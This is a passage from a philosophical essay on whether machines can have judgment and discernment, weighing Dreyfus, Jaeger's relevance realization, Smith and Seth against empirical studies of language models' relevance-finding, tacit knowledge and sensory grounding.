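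Judgment is also unusually easy to learn in Go. Every relevant fact is on the board and every game ends in a clear win or loss, so Go meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition almost perfectly. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, became even stronger without studying any human games. The rules defined success for it, as Dreyfus thought bodies and cultures do for people in the rest of life.

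### Do networks need our bodies to generalise as we do?

In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus drew on neural networks in defending Merleau-Ponty's account of skill. He later wrote that simulated networks show "crucial structural features" of how past experience shapes the way a situation looks to us now.

Dreyfus objected that a network might not generalise as people do. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network could generalise from its examples in countless ways. He thought people generalise alike because they have similar bodies and needs, which affect what they encounter and what counts as success. A network would generalise as we do only if it shared those bodies and needs. In their 1988 article, the Dreyfus brothers wrote that intelligence needs purposes that come from an organism and goals that the organism picks up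 from its culture, and that neural networks still had "a very long way to go".

Networks do sometimes generalise in ways no person would. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that was good at recognising pictures of horses and found that it was responding to a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the program's scores had not revealed the problem.

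Current language models are a harder case for Dreyfus. People ask them about almost anything, and no programmer tells them beforehand which facts will matter. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, defends much of Dreyfus's philosophy but grants that these models can pick out what is relevant without an infinite regress of rules about context. They do it largely through a mechanism called attention. As the model processes a word, it gives each earlier word a score *s* for how much that word should influence the result, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

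share of word j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all the words)

Suppose the model has reached "it" in "The cup fell off the table, and it", and that "cup" scores 2, "table" 1 and "fell" 0. Ignoring the other words, "cup" gets about 67% of the influence, "table" 24% and "fell" 9%. The model repeats this many times, with scores that depend on the results so far, and it learned how to score from examples. It works out the context and which words matter together, so it does not have to identify the context first. This is less clever than it sounds in one respect, because the model compares the word with every earlier word it can take in. But it can't search everything it learned in training the same way, because that knowledge is not stored as a list but in the numbers that determine the scores.

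Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test 13 models directly on the frame problem. Each model had to guide a visitor to a library through a city where ten things were going on, such as mimosa in bloom, delayed trains and an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, and say which of them mattered. Then a path near the café closed, and the visitor asked to take a train to a museum after the library, so the delays, which might not have mattered before, now did. Several of the leading models of the time did consistently well, while results for the small open ones varied.

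This is weak evidence, because Oka scored the answers on a scale designed for the study, and a program can easily check ten facts one at a time. Everyday use of language models is better evidence, because people can ask about any subject and are not trying to test anything.

A system with no body or needs can generalise much as we do, probably in part because it learns from people who have both. Human writing reflects what people notice, want and find similar. For example, language models trained only on text represent colours in ways that partly match how similar the colours look to people. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that bodies and needs shape human ideas of relevance, but wrong that a machine must have its own to learn those ideas. AlphaGo's unexpected move raises a different difficulty for him, since a machine that generalises differently from people may sometimes judge better.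 These points concern what networks can do and do not settle the more radical claim that no computation of any kind can find what is relevant.

### Calculating and caring

Two papers published within weeks of each other in 2026 agree that the old argument about rules no longer applies to neural networks, but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Shakeri thinks networks are still limited because, although they no longer follow written rules, everything they do comes from reducing an error or maximising a score. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger used *Sorge*, or care, to mean the way a human being's own existence is always an issue for that person. Without care, Shakeri argues, a machine calculates relevance but nothing is relevant *to* it. It can assign a 60% chance to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it can't recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of probabilities,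 or that calculating is the wrong response altogether.

Shakeri presents this as an interpretation of machine learning and accepts that the engineering works, which makes the view hard to test. A language model can produce the sentence "this is not a decision to make by adding up costs", sometimes in the right place. Shakeri could answer that training to reduce an error produced that sentence too. But then no behaviour could count against the view. It would be a claim about what machines are, like Polanyi's argument about persons, and not about how well they judge.

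Cheng, by contrast, thinks neural networks have what rule-based programs lacked, and argues for this by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules described everything a language model does, that set would be an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist, and the abilities that make language models valuable must be the ones that readable rules leave out. Cheng compares training to an apprenticeship, in which the learner watches, tries, hears that the result is wrong and one day gets it right without being able to say how. In the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher cuts up an ox with this kind of mastery. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the sharpness of the blade, which all affect one another.

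The proof relies on the fact that the expert systems people built were weaker than language models, but this doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules would be. One line of algebra relates a cyclist's speed, lean and turning radius, which is a counterexample to Cheng's further claim that discrete rules can never capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. A neural network on a digital computer is itself a very long series of discrete steps. Cheng does have good evidence for the more modest claim that many valuable skills are too complicated for anyone to have written out as rules, and that machines can learn some of them anyway.

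### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990, even though an engineer can print out every number in them. Davies wanted something between explicit knowledge and merely behaving as if one followed a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. A system that merely behaves as if it followed a rule may fit other rules equally well. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs may fit both "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone don't reveal which one it relies on.

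Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains using sentences about the Eiffel Tower:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity:** a single internal cause must lie behind all the answers that depend on the same fact. A system that had memorised each sentence about the tower separately would fail.
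- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that concern the fact must share some property that sets this cause to work.

Davies himself thought neural networks failed the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property is common to both. Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and this similarity may be enough to send related sentences through the same internal process.

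The evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They found a part of the network that seemed to matter for a particular fact and changed the numbers there so that the model would, for example, put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then usually gave the new answer even when they reworded the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

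Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or disturbed other facts, and in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the network stores a fact. But the experiment does show that researchers can begin to find out from the inside how a network produces its answers, which Turing thought impossible even for a simple machine.

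Davies's sense of "tacit" is also much thinner than Polanyi's. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, and so can a language model, but for Davies this knowledge is tacit because it guides the system's answers without being written down anywhere as a statement. Some philosophers doubt that this should count as knowledge. Budding sets that dispute aside, and her argument needs only the claim about causes. If her argument succeeds, a system can have tacit knowledge of this thin kind without a body.

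### Learning from the traces of experts

A model trained on experts' work might pick up more than facts. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who helped people with software problems by text chat. Their company gradually introduced a language-model assistant, trained on earlier conversations, that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains went mainly to new and less skilled agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

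The economists also found that the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. So the model had probably learned some of what good agents do and passed it on, though nobody had asked those agents to explain it. When the assistant was out of service, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it rather than just copied it.

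Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to put such knowledge into words. They gave it 320 snippets of online mathematics lessons with children, each ending with a pupil's mistake, followed by replies from a novice tutor and an expert teacher. They asked it to describe how the experts decided what to say. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

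They then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to answer other pupils' mistakes. Each person received one of these guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared them with an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices received | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
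| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, with any number of steps | −0.09 |

The model did no better than the interviewed tutors when it had only its general knowledge, so its advantage came from the traces of expert behaviour. But the traces helped only when the researchers let the model choose how many steps to write.

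The improvement was clearest in tone. The guide from the lessons told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, whereas the interview guide only listed encouragement among many options. Novices who used the guide from the lessons scored higher for caring, but Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness between the two groups. GPT-4o had also written the guide from the lessons, and its ratings may favour replies that resemble its own. In a companion test, it rated its own guided replies above those of the expert teachers. Experienced tutors scored a sample of replies to check the marking, but nobody measured whether the children learned more.

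The language model did for tutors roughly what outsiders had done for chick sexers. But the customer support and the lessons both took place in writing, so the records contained nearly everything the expert and the customer or pupil had exchanged, whereas a nurse's notes about a sick baby leave out much more.

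## Does judgment require being alive and having something at stake?

The old objection to written rules does not apply to neural networks, but a newer argument applies to every program on a digital computer, whether a person wrote it or training produced it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that living things find out what matters to them by a process that no algorithm can capture completely. They call this process relevance realization, a term from earlier work by co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, and they think that even bacteria do it.

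### From an open world to a fragile body

The argument begins by contrasting closed and open worlds, which Jaeger and colleagues call "small" and "large", after the statistician Leonard Savage. A chess program operates in a closed world of 64 squares and fixed sets of pieces and moves, where every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of permitted steps. An organism lives in an open world, where clues are scarce and often misleading and most problems are ill-defined. Nobody could list every feature of a kitchen that might matter to somebody, because a kitchen can be divided into features in endless ways, and the ones that matter have no property in common. So an organism has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem before it can start to reason.

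What matters in an environment also depends on the organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, and a porpoise both live in water. The paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the stickiness but needs a streamlined body. Which properties of water are relevant depends on the water, the organism, and what the organism is trying to do there.

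Jaeger and colleagues argue that the goals must also be the organism's own. A cell makes its own proteins and fats. These work only in the right chemical conditions, which the cell's membrane maintains by controlling what passes in and out, and the membrane is itself built from the cell's fats and proteins. Each part helps to produce the others, and if the process breaks down, the cell dies. Biologists call this self-production *autopoiesis*. It gives the cell a first goal, to keep going, and makes some things good for it and others bad. A program, by contrast, gets its goals from programmers and users. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) adds that a program has nothing to lose, because people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like without affecting how well it works.

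The final step concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to a particular creature. Suppose a bacterium meets sugar and a toxin in the same place. Whether the sugar is an opportunity depends on the bacterium's goals at that moment. The goals it can pursue depend on its abilities, and the actions open to it depend on what its surroundings offer. The bacterium settles on a goal, an action and an opportunity together. Its action then changes the surroundings, which changes the goals and actions available next. Over many generations, evolution adds new goals and actions.

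Because goals, actions and opportunities define one another in this way, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. An algorithm works within variables and rules that somebody has fixed, however indirectly, so they argue that it can imitate relevance realization but never capture it completely. They call it a "pipe dream" to hope for purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people.

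### Does a learning machine live in a closed world?

Jaeger would say that a delivery robot may be in the open world, where dogs, roadworks and children turn up without warning, but that its program is not. Sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, in a format that engineers chose, and the program handles only those numbers. The philosopher John Searle gave a similar answer in 1980 to people who thought that a camera and limbs would let a program understand what its symbols meant. In Bishop and Nasuto's retelling (*From Maps to Metabolism*, 2026), the camera only supplies more symbols, and the motors only turn symbols into movement.

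This shows that the program's inputs have a fixed format, which is a much weaker limit than it sounds. A colour camera with a million pixels, each recording three colours at 256 levels, can deliver 256 to the power of 3,000,000 different pictures, a number with more than seven million digits. The engineers fixed that set when they chose the camera, but they did not decide which pictures would matter or why. Similarly, having only 26 letters in the alphabet hardly limits what people can write about.

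Jaeger and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that a program that can switch between several ways of framing a problem has one larger frame that somebody provided. But by the same argument, people would live in a closed world too. A nurse didn't choose to have three types of colour receptor in her eyes or electrical pulses in her optic nerves. Jaeger answers that living things build their own senses from within, while a robot gets its camera from outside. This difference is important over millions of years, because evolution can produce an eye where there was none. But a nurse who learns to recognise the look of a failing baby is learning to use the senses she already has, as a neural network does with its inputs.

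Jaeger and colleagues also use a regress like Dreyfus's, arguing that a program must define a space to search before it can look for what is relevant, and that defining the space is another search. This applies only to a system that must define the problem before it does anything else. The bacterium in their own example avoids the regress without defining anything. Its ancestors varied, those that swam toward poison died, and the survivors' descendants respond to the right chemicals. If blind trial and error can end the regress in bacteria, Jaeger and colleagues need a further argument that trial and error in training cannot end it in a machine. They argue that the bacterium's trials succeed or fail by whether it survives, whereas the machine's are measured against a target set by somebody else, so their case depends on whether a system's goals are its own.

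### Whose goals?

Relevance does seem to depend on goals, but people often judge well for goals that have little to do with their own survival. The neonatal nurses who noticed infections early were in no danger themselves; the hospital had given them the job of protecting the baby's life. A radiologist who glances at a mammogram for half a second has even less to lose.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the nurse can take on the baby's needs as her own only because she is alive and already knows what it is to need something. That may be how people come to care about anything, but it leaves open whether a system without such a history could detect the same signs of illness once somebody had given it the goal.

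Jaeger and colleagues face a similar problem with the bacterium's goals, which it didn't choose. Natural selection shaped its attraction to sugar, much as training shapes a network's responses. But the bacterium's responses keep it alive, while the network's serve its users, so Jaeger and colleagues regard talk of "reward" in machine learning as a metaphor. This difference doesn't imply that a system working for someone else's benefit will be worse at noticing what that person needs.

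Some researchers who share much of their biology draw the boundary less sharply. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, divide what Jaeger and colleagues call natural agency into four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds the structures that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it within the limits it needs to survive.
- **Agency:** it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
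- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it measures, what it can do and what counts as success for it.

A system may meet only some of these conditions, and researchers could look for each one in cells, chemical mixtures and machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that an organism's purposes come from within, while a hammer's come from its user. But they treat this as one piece of evidence among several, and deny that it separates every organism from every possible machine.

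Whether existing language models are agents depends on which theory of the mind one starts from. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros find that the models easily qualify as agents on a computational view, but that their agency is very doubtful on theories that tie the mind to a living body. We can't use either conclusion to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

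### Can a computer follow a circle?

If goals depend on actions and actions depend on goals, a program may seem to have nowhere to start. Yet computers handle mutual dependence all the time. Suppose that an animal's urge to explore, *g*, rises with the number of opportunities it sees, *a*, and that it sees more opportunities the more it explores:

g = 1 + a/2

a = 1 + g/2

Neither quantity has a value until the other does. A program can start by guessing that both are zero and then apply the two rules repeatedly. Both values go to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2, the only value that satisfies both rules. Real circular dependencies may never settle like this, but a program can still follow them one step at a time, as ecologists do when they model fox and rabbit populations that depend on each other.

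The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a stronger claim about life, which was that he had proved no computer could fully model a cell. In his model, the cell forms a closed loop because it produces every process that makes its parts, and he argued that a computer could not fully capture such a loop. In *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) wrote the loop in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for programs, and concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of what they are made of. People who think that minds need living bodies can hardly accept either assumption.

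Jaeger and colleagues concede that a program can simulate Rosen's loop, and that Rosen missed the point by asking whether life is computable. They argue that a cell differs from the simulation because its parts physically build one another. The enzymes that make enzymes must be present before any of them can be made, which the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. But a living cell doesn't solve this problem either, because it inherits a working set of parts from its parent. Only the first cells had to solve it, and how they did so is a question about the origin of life.

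They now base their argument on the claim that nobody can completely *formalize* life, meaning describe it in exact symbols and rules. This may be true, but it makes it harder to prove what computers can't do. Turing could prove that no program solves the halting problem because he could state that problem exactly. If relevance realization can't be stated exactly, nobody can prove in the same way that computers are incapable of it. They also compare their argument to Gödel's theorem, but this is only an analogy, since the theorem is not about bacteria.

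People cannot list all future possibilities either. The fire officer who thought of lifting a woman with a ladder belt did not start from a complete list of a belt's uses, and neither does a language model that suggests a new use for one. A program's possible outputs do form a fixed set mathematically, since they are all strings of known symbols, but the same is true of all the sentences that anyone will ever write in English.

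### A forecast is not a storm

If Jaeger and colleagues are right, relevance realization is not a computation. But a computer can give the right answer about a process without being that kind of process. Astronomers use computers to predict eclipses to the second, for example, although planets do not compute their orbits.

Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto add that a weather model may forecast a storm correctly and still not be a storm. Both points are sound, and they matter a great deal to the question of whether a simulated mind feels anything. But the forecast is still useful to a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour. A judgment that a baby needs a doctor is much more like a forecast than like rain, because what matters is that it is right and comes in time.

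The word "completely" matters here too, because a program that lacks some part of what living things do may still judge as well as a nurse, who also overlooks things. To show that it can't, someone would have to identify the missing part and show that judgments get worse without it.

Jaeger came closer to this when he said which tasks algorithms would fail at. He expected programs to beat people at chess, Go, complicated scheduling, long mathematical proofs and filling in missing text. He thought they could not compete in choosing their own goals, using common sense, handling ambiguous or ill-defined problems and changing their frame of reference. Much of this bold prediction has held up poorly. Jaeger wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, but language models now produce explanations of puns and clarifying questions about vague requests. His prediction about goals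 has held up better, because people still give these systems their tasks.

### Turning the theory into a program

In *Realize What Matters*, computer scientists Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) used relevance realization as a guide to building software. They took two ideas from Vervaeke and from Jaeger and colleagues: that relevance depends on the task, and that it emerges as a person goes back and forth between the parts of a situation. Their system, R3CON, answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once.

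They illustrate it with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. They ask whom the vampire killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship, which does not by itself implicate Dracula. The captain wrote in the ship's log that he meant to tie his hands to the wheel, so the corpse must be his. Other documents suggest that the pale stranger his crew saw on board was Dracula.

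R3CON works in three stages:

1. A language model writes a note on what each document contributes to the question. It then reads every document again with the notes on all the *other* documents beside it, and writes a new note. It does not see its earlier note on the same document, in case that note overlooked something.
2. The model uses the notes to choose a way of organising the facts, such as a table of deaths with the victim, the cause and the evidence, and fills it in from the original documents.
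3. A program that can write and run code searches the result and answers the question.

R3CON found all 13 victims. Nine rival systems all failed to account for the deaths on the ship, one because it had discarded its notes on the deaths before it read that Dracula was aboard. On two standard tests of answering questions about large document collections, R3CON scored 19.88 and 8.42 percentage points higher than the best rival. With a small language model, it also beat a coding agent that used a much larger one, at less than a third of the cost.

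So an ordinary algorithm can handle a modest version of the circle, in which each document's importance depends on what the others contain, by reading the documents twice. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly say that this is still a closed world, because the researchers supplied both the question and the documents. The experiment also doesn't test where goals come from. But it is evidence against the idea that relevance must be settled before an algorithm can begin, since the corpse at the helm became relevant only on the second reading.

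### Machines that need something

Engineers can also give a machine needs of its own. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to derive an animal's rewards from the state of its body, and the same method works for a robot. The robot has an internal quantity, such as battery charge *h*, and an ideal level *h\**. In a simple version with one need, its drive is the square of the shortfall or excess, and its reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive:

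reward = (h\* − h before)² − (h\* − h after)²

Suppose the ideal battery level is 100. At 40, a charge of 20 units gives the robot a reward of 60² − 40² = 2,000. At 80, the same charge gives only 20² − 0² = 400, and at 100 it gives −400, because it pushes the battery past the ideal. Nobody has to tell the robot that a charging point matters more when its battery is low. What counts as an opportunity depends on the robot's condition, as it does for the bacterium.

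In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who proposed the theory of somatic markers, suggested building robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that the machine would have a body to protect. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a version of the idea in software. They trained neural networks to recognise pictures of digits and clothes, and made each network's classifications raise or lower its own ability to learn, so that a mistake could damage the network that made it. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

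This is some evidence that having something at stake can improve learning in a changing world, and that the benefit doesn't require life. These networks had no metabolism, and the researchers could have restored them from a copy. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the designers imposed the need, so it isn't the network's own. To satisfy them, a machine would have to build and repair its own hardware according to its own goals. Jaeger doubts that anyone will manage this soon, and expects that if a machine ever has general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory. But nobody has shown that a machine that made its own parts would notice more than one that only had to maintain them.

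### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith proposed a different requirement for judgment in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He called what computers do *reckoning*, which covers calculation, classification and prediction, including the kind that neural networks learn. He defined *judgment* as deliberate thought by a thinker who is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right. Such a thinker knows that every description of the world leaves something out, cares whether a description fits, and will give it up if it does not, even if that means losing something. Smith built on a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

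For example, a clerk enters a 7.0-kilogram baby's weight as 70 kilograms. A program that only reckons will multiply the dose per kilogram by 70. A nurse looks at the syringe, then at the baby, and stops. She treats the record as a claim about the child in front of her, and she cares more about the child than about the record.

Part of this question is about performance. A program can check whether a recorded weight is possible for the patient's age, one with a camera can compare the record with the baby, and researchers can measure how often such a system catches the mistake. The rest is about commitment. Smith would deny that a program cared about the child even if it caught every error, and measuring error rates cannot settle whether it cares. The question still matters in practice, since people trust a colleague partly because they expect her to keep caring in situations nobody has tested.

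Jaeger and colleagues cite Smith to support their view that machines cannot care, but his position differs from theirs. A bacterium has relevance realization as they define it, but it certainly lacks what Smith calls judgment, an ideal that people grow into through upbringing and culture and often fail to reach. In his view, being alive is therefore not enough for judgment. He criticized the systems that engineers knew how to build, and did not claim that no machine could ever have judgment.

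### Discernment without experience

Many people suspect that a machine cannot really discern anything because it isn't conscious, meaning that it doesn't feel like anything to be that machine. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so computers probably aren't conscious. On his account, the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and feelings are how the creature experiences that regulation. He also thinks that brains, unlike computers, have no clear division between a program and the material that runs it. Bishop and Nasuto reach a similar conclusion, tying consciousness to metabolism, though they allow that an artificial system with the right physical organisation might be conscious.

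Functionalists disagree. They hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything that did the same job would have the same state. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of this in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. The person behaves as before and says nothing has changed. Chalmers argued that it would be strange if consciousness faded while the person sincerely reported vivid colours, and just as strange if it vanished with a single chip. Seth answers that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. Besides passing signals, living nerve cells feed themselves and clear away waste, and perhaps no chip could replace everything that matters about them.

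Neither side has an experiment that would settle this, but we can address the question of discernment without one. Seth separates consciousness from intelligence and warns against assuming that they come together. Jaeger and colleagues in effect separate them too, because they insist that a bacterium picks out what matters without being aware of anything. They treat consciousness as a much later development and admit that their account of it is speculative. On their theory, then, a machine's lack of experience could not be why it lacks discernment.

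Human discernment is also often pre-conscious. The people in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment reacted to syllables they could not identify. A patient known as TN lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain through two strokes and reported seeing nothing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk down a corridor without his stick and did not tell him that they had put boxes and other objects in the way. He walked around all of them and afterwards did not know he had done so. If a person can pick out an obstacle and avoid it without any experience of seeing it, a machine's lack of experience doesn't by itself show that it cannot pick things out.

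Consciousness may still contribute something. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with this condition, called blindsight, have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. They also seldom use what they detect unless someone prompts them to guess, and what they detect is crude compared with the look of a sick baby. A nurse's first impression may arise before she is aware of it, but she learned to form such impressions during years of conscious attention, and she is conscious when she decides whether to trust this one. Perhaps people need conscious experience to learn discernment or to act on it unprompted. Nobody can yet measure whether machines feel anything, so to find out whether they need it too, researchers would have to study how well machines learn and when they act.

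## What does a machine miss without a body, and what does a robot body add?

Most people learn what velvet is like by touching it and what vinegar is like by smelling it. A language model trained only on text has done neither, but it has processed a huge number of descriptions by people who have. Researchers can ask people and models the same questions to measure how much sensory knowledge models gain from those descriptions.

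### What words carry

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four language models rated about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, in which thousands of people rated the words on 18 features. Seven features were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, including interoception, and five concerned parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the torso. The researchers asked the models the same questions, but had to ask how "human beings" experience each thing because the ChatGPT models kept replying that they had no body.

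People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Parts of the body (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
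| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Even GPT-4, the best of the four, did worst on movement. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the use of hands and arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers may seldom mention which parts of the body they use, or that people may have to make a movement to know what it involves. More detailed descriptions would help only in the first case, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

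Those models date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and movement. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far below the 0.87 expected between two groups of people.

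The models did much worse when nobody told them which features to consider. A person asked what comes to mind for an abstract word such as "art" may mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models listed more words that merely go with "art" and fewer feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers for 293 abstract nouns into four categories and compared how often people and models used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Larger models were no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

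This matters for discernment because noticing something means bringing it to mind unprompted. A model may correctly answer whether grief affects the stomach, yet leave the stomach out when it describes grief. However, the experiment measured how closely the models resemble people, not how well they judge. Training may also explain part of the gap, since models trained only to predict text were somewhat closer to people than models further trained as assistants.

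### What blind people know about colour

People born blind also learn about colour, and they understand more than isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow. Philosophers since John Locke have often assumed that they could learn only such facts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021), a US research agency. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind adults also judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted adults do.

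Some of this knowledge is of things a teacher would not think to mention. Sighted people tend to judge red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found a weaker form of the same tendency in people who had been blind from an early age.

The details are less reliable. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind since birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted Dutch speakers, how much people experience 100 things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind participants rated sight 4.09 on average and the sighted participants rated it 4.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the two groups agreed less about which things are especially visual (a correlation of 0.55) than about which have a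 strong smell (0.94). The blind participants rated perfume as less visual than the sighted participants did, perhaps because they knew less about the bottles, and rated kerosene as more visual.

Speed and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which had information about features that they didn't use unprompted.

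So people can learn a lot about a sense they have never had, but this doesn't show that they could have learned it without a body. A blind child handles bananas, smells them and hears other people talk about the same ones. The blind participants in the Dutch study gave touch higher ratings than the sighted participants, which suggests that they use touch to make up for some of what they cannot see. A model trained only on text has no senses it could use this way.

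### Do pictures close the gap?

Many language models now learn from pictures as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved on GPT-3.5 most for features connected with sight. The strength of a feature's connection with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Google's two models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on images very well, because GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

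Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a fairer comparison by testing text models against versions of the same models with vision added. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining a scene, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back, or whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Across four pairs of models, adding vision raised the score by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

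The scores for different senses are more surprising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had the highest score overall.

| | Sight, shape and position | Sound, touch, taste and smell | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.6% | 69.0% |

The model did at least as well as people on the senses it lacked entirely. It did badly on sight, the one sense for which it had some training, mostly because it struggled to predict how shapes and limbs would look after moving. Only seven graduate students provided the human answers, so its small lead on sound, touch, taste and smell means little. But if the model's main problem were that it had never felt or tasted anything, it should have done worst on questions about touch and taste. Those questions often ask for comparisons that people put into words, such as which fruit has the roughest skin,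 while people rarely write down which way the opening faces in the bottom half of a figure 3.

Yang and colleagues asked all their questions in words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 544 questions, more than half of which included a picture. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same ability with different details. The researchers chose questions that were easy to explain and that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

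The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

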